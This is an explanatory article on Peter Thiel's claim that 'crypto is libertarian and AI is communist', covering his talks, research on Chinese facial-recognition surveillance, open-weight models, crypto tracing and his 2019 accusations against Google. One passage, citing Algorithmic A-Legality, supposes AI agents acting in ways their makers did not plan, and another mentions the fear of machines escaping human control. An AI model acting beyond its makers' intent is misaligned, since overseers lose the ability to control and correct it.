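# Peter Thiel's claim that "AI is communist, crypto is libertarian" and the argument about China

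## What did Thiel mean by calling AI communist and crypto libertarian?

Peter Thiel is an American investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. On 31 January 2018 he told an audience at Stanford University that "crypto is libertarian and AI is communist". He meant that cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin tend to spread power out, while artificial intelligence tends to concentrate it in large companies and states, especially the Chinese state. He repeated the line for years. He showed the same distrust of centralized power when he attacked Google's work in China in 2019 and when he later opposed worldwide rules on AI.

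Thiel was part of the industry he was describing. According to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a post for readers of the forum LessWrong, he was the first outside investor in Facebook, a major investor in the AI lab DeepMind and a founding investor in OpenAI. In late 2019 he still sat on Facebook's board.

### The evening at Stanford

Thiel made the claim in a public conversation about technology and politics with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. The historian Niall Ferguson moderated. Thiel and Hoffman had met in a philosophy class as students, according to The Stanford Daily's *Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman talk political progressiveness, inequality in Silicon Valley* (2018), and had backed opposite sides in the 2016 presidential election.

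Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018) reports that Ferguson asked what anyone could do about authoritarian regimes that use technology to clamp down on freedom. Hoffman answered that such regimes had learned over time to "game" technology, social media and the internet to oppress people. He remained "optimistic, but not utopian" that creative minds would find ways to turn information back toward freedom. Thiel said that forces of centralization and decentralization were at work in technology and even in politics, then made his remark about crypto and AI. He was suggesting that some technologies suit authoritarian governments better than others do, a basic disagreement with Hoffman's view that such governments had learned to misuse technology.

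The technology site CTOvision gives a fuller version of the quote, though it also attributes Hoffman's phrase about optimism to Thiel. In that version, Thiel first said "Crypto is decentralizing, AI is centralizing", then offered the political labels as a more ideological way to frame the same thought.

Thiel's claim rests on how the two technologies work. A cryptocurrency is digital money that works without a bank. Many computers keep copies of one ledger of payments, and only the holder of a secret key can spend the coins tied to it. Most modern AI comes from machine learning, in which engineers feed a program large amounts of data and the program adjusts itself until its predictions fit the data. Better predictions about people usually require more data about them, and the organisations that hold such data in bulk are large ones, such as Google or a government.

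Accounts differ on what prompted the remark. According to crypto.news' *Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman*, Ferguson asked whether politics would keep dividing into left and right or split along another line, such as authoritarian against democratic. If so, Thiel was proposing centralization against decentralization as a dividing line, and he hedged by calling this kind of prediction a "treacherous business". The same account says Hoffman replied that crypto is "anarchy" and AI is "the rule of law". His labels are consistent with Thiel's description but reverse the judgement. A central power can enforce fair rules as well as spy on people, and if nobody controls a system, nobody can stop a fraud in it. Whether centralization is bad depends on who holds the power and what limits them, which the slogan doesn't address.

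### What the slogan claims

Thiel explained the slogan at more length in two talks in the autumn of 2019. He spoke by video to COSM, a technology conference held from 23 to 25 October, as Mind Matters (2019) reported. On 13 November he gave a lecture to the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, which published the transcript as the *2019 Wriston Lecture* (2019). Together, the talks show that the slogan contains three claims, any one of which could be true while the others were false.

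One claim is that AI concentrates data and control in a few organizations. In the COSM transcript, Mind Matters' *COSM Speaker Peter Thiel* (2021), Thiel describes centralization as "Google, Google-like governments" controlling all the world's information. "Communist" here means that a single centre knows and decides a great deal. It can't mean common ownership or rule by workers, because Google is a private company with shareholders.

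Thiel also made a claim about what the centre can do with its data. At the Manhattan Institute, an audience member asked him why AI was communist. He first said that AI was a buzzword that could mean almost any generation of computers, the killer robot of the *Terminator* films, or the "creepy social credit scoring things in China". In practice, he said, the main applications people talked about used large amounts of data to monitor people, until the system knew more about them than they knew about themselves. In the extreme case, this might solve what he called an Austrian economics problem.

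Thiel was referring to an old argument against central planning, which Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek made in the first half of the twentieth century. To run an economy, a planner has to know what millions of people want and what they would give up to get it. That knowledge is scattered, and much of it is never written down. Mises and Hayek argued that only market prices bring it together, so even clever planners fail. Thiel suggested that a computer with enough data about everybody might hold the missing knowledge, and so "enable communism to work". He then narrowed the claim, saying communism might work "at least as a political theory", if perhaps less so as an economic one. He called AI "a Leninist thing", after Lenin, who built the Soviet state around a single disciplined party.

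Thiel did not spell out the difference between the two theories, but his COSM talk partly explains it. When asked there how a communist party could run companies that compete with America's best, he said he did not think centralized communism was much good at creativity. He thought Chinese firms were dangerous because they copied so fast, much as the Soviet Union had copied the atom bomb within four years. So he doubted that surveillance would make a planned economy inventive. Keeping a party in power is easier, because a government that can see who is discontented and whom they talk to can act before they organise, without needing to know the right price of steel.

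The last claim is that the Chinese Communist Party "hates crypto and loves AI". Thiel said this in 2018, according to the clip archive Grabien's *Peter Thiel*, and he said much the same in both 2019 talks. At the Manhattan Institute he called AI "literally communist" on this ground and added that China's preference "tells you something". The reasoning is that people who want control above all else will be good judges of which tools give them control.

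This inference is weaker than it sounds. Democratic governments and private companies were keen on AI too, and a dictator's liking for a technology may show only that it is useful. The Party's dislike of crypto is stronger evidence, because the Chinese state welcomes most new technology but has singled this one out for rejection. Thiel himself gave a counterargument in an August 2024 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, which *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* excerpts. He said the Party was "crazy-fanatical" about staying in control and for that reason might put brakes on AI that Silicon Valley would not. He pointed to China's big internet companies, which had looked like natural instruments of Party power but which people could also use to organise. He put the rough odds at 80% more control and 20% loss of control, and guessed that 20% had been too much for the Party, which pushed aside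 founders such as Jack Ma of Alibaba and put functionaries in effective charge. He called all this very speculative and said he was not at all sure it was right, but if it is, the Party likes AI only when it can supervise it.

Thiel also used the word "communist" partly to needle Silicon Valley, which he had called a "one-party state" at Stanford. He told the Manhattan Institute that ideology usually comes with "a certain veil on it", and that since people are happy to call crypto libertarian, they could give AI a political name too. At COSM he said that Silicon Valley was probably far too enamored of AI, partly because AI expressed a "left-wing centralized zeitgeist". This is an accusation about the Valley's motives, and he gave no evidence for it in either talk beyond the resemblance between a centralized technology and a centralizing politics.

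### The pendulum

Thiel presented his talk at COSM, which the writer George Gilder hosted, as a loose review of Gilder's book *Life After Google*. In 1969, he said, people expected the computer age to end in massive centralization, with a few large machines serving a few large companies and governments. He recalled an early *Star Trek* episode about a planet ruled by a computer, where the people were peaceful and docile and nothing ever happened. By 1999, he said, the Soviet Union had collapsed and people expected the internet to break up every concentration of power. By 2019, in his account, everyone again foresaw a world of giant databases.

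Thiel argued that the crowd had been wrong both times. Computing decentralized after 1969 and began to centralize again after 1999, so the contrarian bet in 2019 was on another swing toward decentralization and privacy. Two earlier swings are weak evidence for a third. Thiel himself also did not describe everything as centralized. At Stanford the year before, Hoffman suggested checking news by the reliability of its source, and Thiel objected that information systems were much too decentralized for that, The Stanford Daily reported.

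Still, Thiel's bet that the pendulum would swing the other way suggests that he didn't mean the slogan as a claim that AI makes communism inevitable. He told the COSM audience that technology is "about people", that its course is "not deterministic", and that to think otherwise would be a kind of "Marxist historicism", the belief that impersonal forces drive history toward a fixed end. At the Manhattan Institute he allowed for "some complicated, intermediate hybrid" of communist AI and libertarian crypto, and thought that any of these futures would arrive more slowly than people expected.

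That lecture was mainly about what happens when a good thing gets bigger. In one example, Thiel said Margaret Thatcher embraced the European project in the late 1970s to crush Britain's unions and got a Brussels bureaucracy along with the free trade. In another, he said that making the world safe for container shipping now meant making it safe for "the Chinese Communist One World State". His worry about AI was similar, that when something grows past a certain size, its politics change.

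If people decide where technology goes, it matters what Thiel was building. Within weeks of the lecture, Boing Boing (2019) objected that the man warning about an all-seeing eye had helped found Palantir, whose data analytics served ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. The objection is fair as a point about consistency, though the warning could be sound even if the person giving it sells surveillance tools. Thiel had in effect answered it at COSM, when asked about antitrust cases against the big technology companies. He first disclosed his seat on Facebook's board and said it obliged him to be "pretty careful". He then argued that the likely alternative to Silicon Valley was Chinese technology companies under Party control, which would be even bigger, more centralized and "literally communist", rather than a crypto-anarchist utopia. On this view American centralization is the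 lesser evil, which is a coherent position and also a convenient one for a Facebook director. It also means that the slogan alone isn't enough to judge whether a given AI company is a danger or a defence, because for Thiel that depends on which country the company serves.

### A technology's political valence

Thiel stated the idea most clearly after ChatGPT had changed what most people meant by AI, in an interview with the conservative radio host Hugh Hewitt on 15 February 2023. In the transcript, *Peter Thiel On The Rise Of The Machines And Xi, The CCP* (Hewitt, 2023), he called the new systems probably the biggest event in technology since the iPhone. When Hewitt asked what would happen if the worst actors got the best AI, Thiel replied that the worst actors were probably something like the Chinese Communist Party, and he returned to his slogan. He said that technology was in some ways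 neutral and that it was always a question of how humans would use it, but that a technology could also have a valence, a lean toward one kind of politics. Crypto's valence was libertarian, he said, and AI's was communist because AI was a way to centralize and monitor data.

On this reading, each technology makes some uses easier and cheaper than others, but people can still resist that tendency. The slogan is then consistent with what Thiel had said at COSM about human choice, but it is harder to test. A hospital that reads scans with AI or a police force that traces Bitcoin payments does not refute it. Testing it would require knowing how most people and institutions use each technology over many years.

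ChatGPT had not changed Thiel's idea of what AI was for. He told Hewitt that China "has had AI for a decade", which makes sense only if AI means cameras, databases and the software that searches them. He did extend the idea from watching people to influencing them, and agreed with Hewitt that the Chinese-owned video app TikTok was an AI weapon, since it feeds people material that polarizes and "deranges" them. He also said that in a sense the computers had taken over China, and compared the country to the robot Cylons of *Battlestar Galactica*. But in the same remark he called Xi Jinping a communist dictator, so in his picture a person still controls the machines.

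The slogan's worry about communism differs from the best-known fear about AI, which is that machines will escape human control. The worry about communism would remain even if AI obeyed its owners perfectly, and that obedience might make it worse. Thiel was an early funder of MIRI, a research institute devoted to the fear of losing control, and spoke at the first summit of the effective altruism movement in 2013. He complained to Hewitt that conversations about AI got "deranged very quickly" once people asked whether it would replace human beings or destroy the world.

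By the end of the interview, Thiel was questioning whether crypto was libertarian. He had known since PayPal that digital money could undermine its makers' political aims. He told the COSM audience that he had started the company as a libertarian project to free people's money from central monetary authorities. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Patriot Act, the state learned to follow electronic payments more precisely, and money that was decentralizing in theory ended up allowing more control. In 2019 he had still called Bitcoin "the real thing", but he told Hewitt in the interview that people at the FBI would like all criminals to use crypto because it made them easier to catch. He asked whether crypto was a decentralizing technology at all if a government could monitor everyone's payments that way, or whether it was "actually a version of AI".

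## Does AI concentrate power, and does crypto disperse it?

Collecting information in one place does not by itself give anyone power, so Thiel's slogan needs an argument connecting the two. Six months after the Stanford event, the economists Brynjolfsson and Benzell offered one in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (2018). They argued that information technology lets organisations gather knowledge once scattered among many people, which makes it easier to centralize decisions too. For example, a head office that can see every shop's sales by the minute has less reason to leave the ordering to shop managers. They thought such centralization could be valuable but could also lead to inequality and corruption. Their argument is probably the best general defence of what Thiel said about AI, because it applies whether or not anyone intends to centralize decisions.

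### Surveillance in China

Most of the hard evidence concerns the Chinese police. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether facial recognition helps the Chinese state keep control. It matches 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, to records of what local police forces bought from facial-recognition firms. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

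Police forces bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the software appear to cause protests.

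Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police don't control. They found that weather that usually goes with unrest had less effect in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition. Where the police's stock of the technology was one standard deviation larger, the effect was about a quarter smaller. A similar increase in the combined stock of software and high-resolution cameras cut the effect in half. Cameras without the software made no such difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies.

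The figure of a quarter is uncertain, since the margin of error in the main estimate is about as large as the effect. It also describes unrest that may or may not happen depending on the weather, and protests over deeper grievances may be harder to prevent.

The study also found that within two years of winning a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, a rise of 49%. Some of the extra products were for commercial customers, and these firms were more likely to start exporting. Police demand seems to have helped firms make new products, even if most were modest improvements, whereas Thiel had doubted that centralized communism was very good at creativity. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

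Newer work with different data supports the same conclusion. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, used 8.2 million street-view images to map China's cameras and compared the map with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests, but they reduced protest within about 200 metres and seem to have pushed some of it a short distance away. The paper's explanation is that facial recognition lets the police identify organisers and reach them before a crowd forms.

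Xu (2020) compared Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance at different times. Once they had it, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. A ruler who can't identify opponents has to keep most people fairly content. With surveillance to identify them, the ruler may arrest a few and spend less on everyone else. If that is right, surveillance makes a state more controlling and less generous, which fits Thiel's word "Leninist" much better than "communist".

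Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that the evidence on how well the technology has worked in China is ambiguous, because public dissent kept rising as surveillance spread. Freedom House, which keeps the count they rely on, logged 5,343 protests and other acts of dissent in 2025, 44% more than the year before (*China Dissent Monitor 2025*). It logged 846 in the second quarter of 2026, down 45% on a year earlier, but attributes much of the fall to a censorship campaign that removed protest posts from social media (*China Dissent Monitor 2026*, 2026).

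These totals can't settle the matter. Unpaid wages drove many of the protests in 2025 as the economy slowed, and there might have been many more without facial recognition. The studies of police purchases are better evidence because they compare places within China.

A deeper objection is that AI is bad at finding opponents whom the police do not already know. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) gives the example of software that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99% of the time. It will catch nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. If the police investigate everyone it flags, they waste time and make enemies, but setting it to flag fewer people means missing some of the ten.

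Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic, which seems too strong. Software that was right 99.99% of the time would flag about 100 innocent people in the same million, and a ruthless government might find that usable. They argue more convincingly that people adapt. Protesters in 2022 held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to find. They also accept that AI is good at confirming a suspect's identity, so their argument is compatible with the finding that facial recognition reduces protest.

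AI's lean toward control may not come from the technology itself. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. AI imports from the United States did not show the same bias toward such governments. If AI inherently favored one kind of politics, the seller's country would probably matter less.

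### Can a computer replace prices?

Thiel also suggested in 2019 that enough data might make central planning work. Hayek (1945) had argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the necessary knowledge is too scattered. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know about the mine. To get the same result, a planner would have to find out how easily each manufacturer could do without tin, and keep that information up to date. Much of the necessary knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which ship is sailing half empty. A faster computer would help with the calculations, but Hayek's objection was mostly about the difficulty of getting the data for them.

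In January 2020, Thiel and his interviewer, Peter Robinson, discussed this topic before the Mont Pelerin Society, a free-market group that Hayek founded (Thiel and Robinson, 2020, *China, Globalization, Capitalism, Silicon Valley, Political Correctness, and Exceptionalism*). Robinson quoted Hayek's remark that an all-knowing planner was "a somewhat comic fiction" and Milton Friedman's view that economic freedom creates pressure for political freedom. The question is whether AI would overturn both ideas.

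Thiel thought Chinese totalitarianism might exhaust itself, perhaps because of the country's ageing population, but he didn't think anyone should assume it would. He thought China could get a long way by copying, maybe to half of the Western standard of living. When Robinson remarked that Thiel was not treating AI as a game changer, Thiel agreed that the talk about it was "somewhat exaggerated". He expected "more powerful Leninist controls" alongside some markets. Farmers could sell their cabbages while face recognition tracked people everywhere, and he thought this hybrid "might work for longer than we'd like".

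This is a much weaker claim than the one he made to the Manhattan Institute two months earlier. If farmers sell cabbages at market prices, prices still coordinate economic activity as Hayek said they did, and AI has not replaced them. Thiel's hybrid is a challenge to Friedman rather than Hayek, since it has economic freedom without the political freedom that was supposed to follow. The evidence on facial recognition gives that challenge some support.

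Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) take the challenge to Hayek further than Thiel did. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, they argue that powerful AI could weaken Hayek's argument by turning know-how that people used to carry in their heads into something a company can record and own, and by letting head offices make sense of far more information. They predict bigger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and say early evidence largely fits. They also warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power, but describe choices that could still favour decentralization. In a reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb agrees that centralization is a real possibility.

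The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023, reprinted in the Khaleej Times) thinks AI may have changed the conditions Hayek's argument assumed, even if no government ever uses it to plan an economy. He grants that a language model may never capture the kind of knowledge that "cannot enter into statistics". But Hayek assumed that markets keep information dispersed, and Acemoglu points out that the companies leading AI, such as Google and Microsoft, are in the business of centralizing information. On this view, Thiel was right to mention Google alongside governments.

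Dictatorships have the extra problem that people lie to them. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that local officials report whatever makes them look competent, and that citizens hide what they think. A model trained on such data can give leaders a precise but false picture. So a planned economy looks least likely to work in China, the country Thiel had in mind.

### Who controls an AI model?

The case that AI concentrates power in companies begins with cost. Training one of the strongest models takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and serving its users takes more chips. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres. Very few organisations can compete at that level, and the others mostly rent chips from those that can.

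Thiel has also explained Silicon Valley's concentration in a way that has little to do with AI. He told Robinson that small companies win when there are new things to do, and that by 2020 there seemed to be fewer new things to do, so the returns went to the large firms. If slow innovation was the cause, a burst of new technology should help start-ups. AI has brought such a burst, and start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic grew out of it, but they needed enormous sums of money and the big companies' computers.

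Open-weight models are the best counterexample to Thiel's claim. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and some developers let anyone download the file. In 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and many US companies use them. So companies in a communist country are giving away the decentralized version of AI, while most of the leading American labs keep their best weights private.

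Suppose a lawyer wants a model to summarise a client's private letters and can get the same model in two ways.

If the lawyer uses the developer's website, the letters travel to the developer's servers. The developer may promise not to keep them or train on them, but the lawyer has to trust that promise, and a court may be able to order the developer to hand over whatever it has stored. The developer can also change the model overnight, so that it refuses questions it answered yesterday. It can close the lawyer's account, or a government can order it to.

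If the lawyer downloads the weights and runs them on their own computer, the letters never have to leave the office. The model stays the same until the lawyer changes it, and the lawyer can retrain it for legal work or remove some of its restrictions. Nobody else can switch it off, and the developer can't take back the file, though it can stop releasing new versions.

The second arrangement does move power to the user, with some limits. The largest open-weight models need machines that cost far more than an office computer, so many businesses run them on rented servers, whose owners can cut them off. The developer also chose the training data, so a Chinese model may avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre wherever it runs, unless somebody retrains it. Open-weight models usually trail the strongest closed ones, and users still depend on a well-funded company to make new models.

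Open weights also give people little help against a police force. A citizen with a model on a laptop has no cameras, no database of faces and no power of arrest, and the police can download the same model. Open weights therefore weaken the claim that AI must concentrate power in a few companies much more than the claim that it helps governments watch people.

### Who controls the coins?

In December 2021 Thiel was still hopeful about crypto. A summary of his interview in the Hoover Institution's *Make Ticker Tape Parades Great Again* (2021) lists why cryptocurrency "may just save the world" as one of the topics. But he had already admitted in 2019 that electronic money had in practice given governments more control, and by 2023 he was wondering whether crypto did the same.

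His doubt has a technical basis. Bitcoin's ledger is public, so anyone can see every payment between addresses. The addresses are strings of characters rather than names, but an investigator who can link one to a person can follow the money from there. Exchanges, which swap crypto for ordinary money, often provide that link because many countries require them to check customers' identities. In 2021 the FBI traced and seized most of the bitcoins that the Colonial Pipeline company had paid hackers as a ransom, which would have been much harder to trace in cash.

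Convenience centralizes crypto too. Many people leave their coins with an exchange such as Coinbase or Binance, which holds the secret keys for them. The customer then has a claim on the company, much like a bank deposit but usually without the insurance. When the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its customers discovered that it had spent billions of dollars of their money. Stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, are even more centralized. Two companies, Tether and Circle, issue most of them. Each holds the reserves behind its tokens and can freeze the tokens at a particular address, which it sometimes does when the police ask.

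But people don't have to use any of these companies. Anyone who keeps their own key can send bitcoins anywhere in the world without permission, and no single company can reverse the payment. In 2021, China forced out its Bitcoin miners, whose computers add new payments to the ledger. China had been home to a large part of the industry, and Bitcoin's total computing power fell by about half within weeks. The network kept working, and by the end of the year miners elsewhere had made up the loss. Few banks or AI companies could survive if a hostile government suddenly shut down half of their computers. Crypto's libertarian side is therefore real, but it mostly benefits people who are willing to look after their own keys.

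### What the Party allows

China expelled the miners as part of a long campaign against cryptocurrency. It closed its domestic exchanges in 2017, and in September 2021 its central bank and other agencies declared all cryptocurrency business illegal. Meanwhile the central bank was testing the digital yuan, which it issues and can monitor. Hong Kong, under Beijing's sovereignty but with its own financial laws, licenses crypto exchanges. So the Party accepts digital money that the state can monitor, and it tolerates some crypto where regulators can watch the companies involved.

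The Chinese government's love of AI also has conditions. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, major Chinese platforms have had to register the details of any recommendation system that could affect public opinion or "social mobilization" since March 2022, and to update the filing when the system changes. Later rules for services that generate text, images or video added identity checks and human review of politically sensitive functions. Major updates can trigger a security review.

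The Party suppresses technology that it can't supervise and welcomes the rest, which explains both policies. Open-weight models are an exception, because China lets its companies publish them even though nobody can supervise a file once it has spread around the world. Perhaps the Party thinks the prestige and influence abroad are worth the risk.

Thiel suggested in the 2024 Rogan interview that the Party might fear losing control through AI, and *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) gives a reason why that fear might grow. Authoritarian states rule partly by threat, and nobody can frighten software into confessing or obeying. If AI agents begin to act in ways their makers did not plan, a regime could face lawbreakers it can't punish, along with many citizens who resent losing their jobs to machines. No direct evidence supports this prediction yet, but it describes a way for AI to weaken a central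 power, which the slogan doesn't account for.

Thiel's remarks about TikTok further complicate the slogan. Mind Matters' *Peter Thiel's Take on What Has Really Happened With AI* reports that, at the COSM conference in 2022, he contrasted TikTok with the centralized AI used inside China, where face recognition was so good that everybody knew they were being watched. In what he called the "full intentional version", TikTok was a weapon to derange Americans through "decentralized and heightened contradictions". He connected it to a book about the United States by Wang Huning, a senior Party official, which he read as a roadmap for setting Americans against one another.

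Thiel offered no proof that anyone designed TikTok for this purpose, and his phrasing suggests he knew it was the extreme version of the theory. But if AI can unite one society under a single authority and divide another, it has more than one political effect. TikTok's feed is centralized in that one company decides how it works, even if its viewers end up with less and less in common. Thiel added that the rivalry between the two countries was partly a question of whose "somewhat dystopian AI" would destroy its own society faster.

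## What did Thiel accuse Google of in 2019, and was it right?

In the summer of 2019, Thiel said that Google had made a "seemingly treasonous" decision to work with China's military and not with the US military. Nobody has produced evidence that Google worked with the Chinese military, and the company was still working with the Pentagon at the time. But within weeks Thiel was arguing more narrowly that research done in China would reach the Chinese army whatever Google intended, a claim that is harder to dismiss.

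### Three questions for Google

Thiel made the accusation on 14 July, in the opening speech of the National Conservatism conference in Washington. He asked three questions, which Gruber (2019) reprinted: how many foreign intelligence agencies had infiltrated Google's "Manhattan Project for AI", whether Google's senior managers believed that Chinese intelligence had thoroughly infiltrated them, and whether that was why they had decided to work with the Chinese military, reasoning that spies would steal the technology if Google didn't hand it over.

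Thiel was comparing DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014, to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atom bombs. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Peter Thiel urges US probe of Google’s ‘seemingly treasonous’ acts* (2019), he called DeepMind's kind of AI a potential "military weapon". He wanted the FBI and the CIA to ask Google his questions "in a not excessively gentle manner".

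In his third question, Thiel took for granted that Google was working with the Chinese military, the claim that most needed proof. The closest support was a remark to a Senate committee in March by General Joseph Dunford, the top US military officer. Dunford said that American companies' work in China gave the Chinese military an indirect benefit, then added that it was "more of a direct benefit". IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military* contrasted this with the view of Elsa Kania, a specialist on Chinese military technology, who knew of no definitive public evidence that Google's activities had directly helped. Even Dunford was only describing who benefited from Google's work, whereas Thiel alleged that Google had decided to work for a foreign army.

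Google called the allegations baseless and questioned Thiel's motives (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). President Trump tweeted that his administration would "take a look". On 24 July the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that he and Trump had looked and were "not aware of any areas" where Google's work with the Chinese government raised concerns. They had met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that week. Mnuchin came away assured that Google did "very minimal" work in China, all of it open-source (Hendel, 2019, *US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin seemingly defuses Donald Trump’s ‘treason’ probe threat*), so he was relying at least partly on Google's own word. But two days later Trump tweeted that there "may or may not be" national security concerns (The Hill, 2019, *Trump hints at investigating Google’s China work over ‘national security concerns’*).

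Thiel's questions about spies have held up better. A Google vice president told Congress in July 2019 that the company saw "no evidence" of Chinese infiltration. But in March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies, and a jury later convicted him. Lohn (2026) warned a congressional commission that the American companies developing AI are often newcomers with little experience of sophisticated espionage. Ding took the trade secrets years after Thiel's speech, though, and he worked in the United States. His case shows that Google was a target, but it is not evidence that Google's managers knew of spies and gave in to them.

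### AI as a military technology

Thiel made his case at greater length on 1 August in a New York Times op-ed, *Good for Google, Bad for America* (2019). He no longer used the word "treasonous" and said the most charitable word for Google was "naïve".

Thiel argued that AI is a military technology and that China's army gets the results of all research done in China. In 2017 Google opened an AI lab in Beijing, and in 2018, after its employees revolted, it announced that it would give up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thiel concluded that Google was helping a rival's army while turning away from its own country's, and that its talk of benefiting the whole world was a way to "evade responsibility for the good of the country".

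Thiel was right that armies want AI. He wrote that fairly mundane tasks, such as recognising objects in pictures and analysing data, can help an army gather intelligence or get through an enemy's computer defences. Project Maven was work of this kind. China's army now wants much more than that. A study of thousands of its procurement requests, described by The Decoder, found that it was testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and finding targets.

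But Thiel also called AI a "dual use" technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. He complained that people forgot this when they imagined a "monolithic" AI pitted against all of humanity. This fits poorly with his slogan, because calling all of AI communist also treats it as monolithic. Thiel's later idea of valence helps a little, since a tool with many uses can still favour one of them. But the op-ed shows only that armies can use AI, which doesn't mean that AI favours military use.

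The op-ed was also dismissive of DeepMind's work on artificial general intelligence, a machine that could rival or replace people. Thiel wrote that DeepMind had gone on three times longer than the Manhattan Project and was "not clearly any closer" to building one. That was a reasonable view in 2019, when DeepMind was best known for beating a champion at the board game Go, but it looks wrong now. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent that DeepMind had helped build, had found a previously unknown security flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. In July 2025 a DeepMind system earned a gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

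Neither result amounts to general intelligence, but they are good evidence that the field had moved closer to it. The SQLite discovery also supports Thiel's main point, since armies and spy agencies use such flaws to break into their enemies' computers. He was wrong to expect that the military uses would come from mundane AI while the effort to build general intelligence made no progress.

### The Beijing lab

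Google announced the lab in December 2017. Fei-Fei Li, the Google scientist who opened it, wrote in *Opening the Google AI China Center* (2017) that it would do basic AI research, publish its work and sponsor conferences. She called it "a small contribution". Fifth Era's *Google to Open Beijing AI Center in Latest Expansion in China* (2017) quoted a news report that described a small group of researchers supported by several hundred of Google's engineers in China.

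Google had been advertising for AI staff in Beijing that year. Fox Business' *Google Builds China Workforce to Develop Artificial Intelligence* reported at least four openings, including one to lead a team working on language processing and data compression, and two in machine learning for Google's cloud business. Both an army and a phone company could use any of this work.

By the time Thiel wrote, the lab had lost both its leaders. Fei-Fei Li went back to Stanford in September 2018, and Jia Li, who ran the lab with her, left two months later, TechNode (2018) reported. In an update to the original announcement, Google says it disbanded the lab two years after the launch and does no AI research in China. Thiel opened his op-ed with DeepMind, which makes the Beijing lab sound like part of a Manhattan Project for AI, but he gave no evidence that DeepMind's work passed through the lab.

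Thiel had better evidence available, which his op-ed doesn't mention. Google had been developing Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and news of the project became public in August 2018. A Google executive told the Senate in July 2019 that the company had ended it (Harding, 2019, *Google Has ‘Terminated’ Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine*). The search engine would have helped the Party control what people could read, which is much closer to Thiel's worry about centralized power than a lab publishing papers.

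### Project Maven

Thiel's description of Maven is accurate but incomplete. Yicai Global's *Why Is Li Feifei Leaving Google's AI Lab?* reports that about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the project and a dozen quit. Google then promised not to renew the contract, but kept working on it until early 2019. In November 2019, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run Maven, said the Pentagon had ended up with products it was "very pleased with".

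Shanahan was speaking on a panel with Kent Walker, a senior Google executive. Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon* (2019) reports that Walker listed other work Google was doing for the Pentagon, including cybersecurity, health care and research on making AI less brittle. Google wouldn't work on weapons, and the year before it had declined to compete for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. So Thiel was right in the op-ed that Google had dropped an AI contract, but wrong in the speech that Google wouldn't work with the US military.

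### What military-civil fusion requires

Thiel's weakest claim was about Chinese rules. He wrote that anyone could confirm the danger by glancing at the Chinese Communist Party's constitution. Xi Jinping had added the principle of "civil-military fusion" to it in 2017, and Thiel said this principle "mandates" sharing all research done in China with the People's Liberation Army.

Kania and Lorand Laskai quote that sentence in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and say that no such obligation exists. The document Thiel cited is the Party's constitution rather than the country's, so it binds only Party members. The passage only lists military-civil fusion among the strategies they should carry out, along with revitalizing the countryside and sustainable development. China's legislature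 had a draft law on fusion by late 2018, but the draft was still making little progress in 2020. Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made the same mistake as Thiel, both saying that Chinese law forced companies to share technology with the military.

Chinese leaders promoted military-civil fusion because there was little of it. State-owned arms makers dominated military contracts, and the army had trouble getting technology from the more inventive private companies. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2% of private high-tech firms did any defence work, mostly in supporting roles. Firms could also resist the government. When regulators asked the taxi app Didi for data on its users, it gave them paper printouts, which were much harder to use than digital files.

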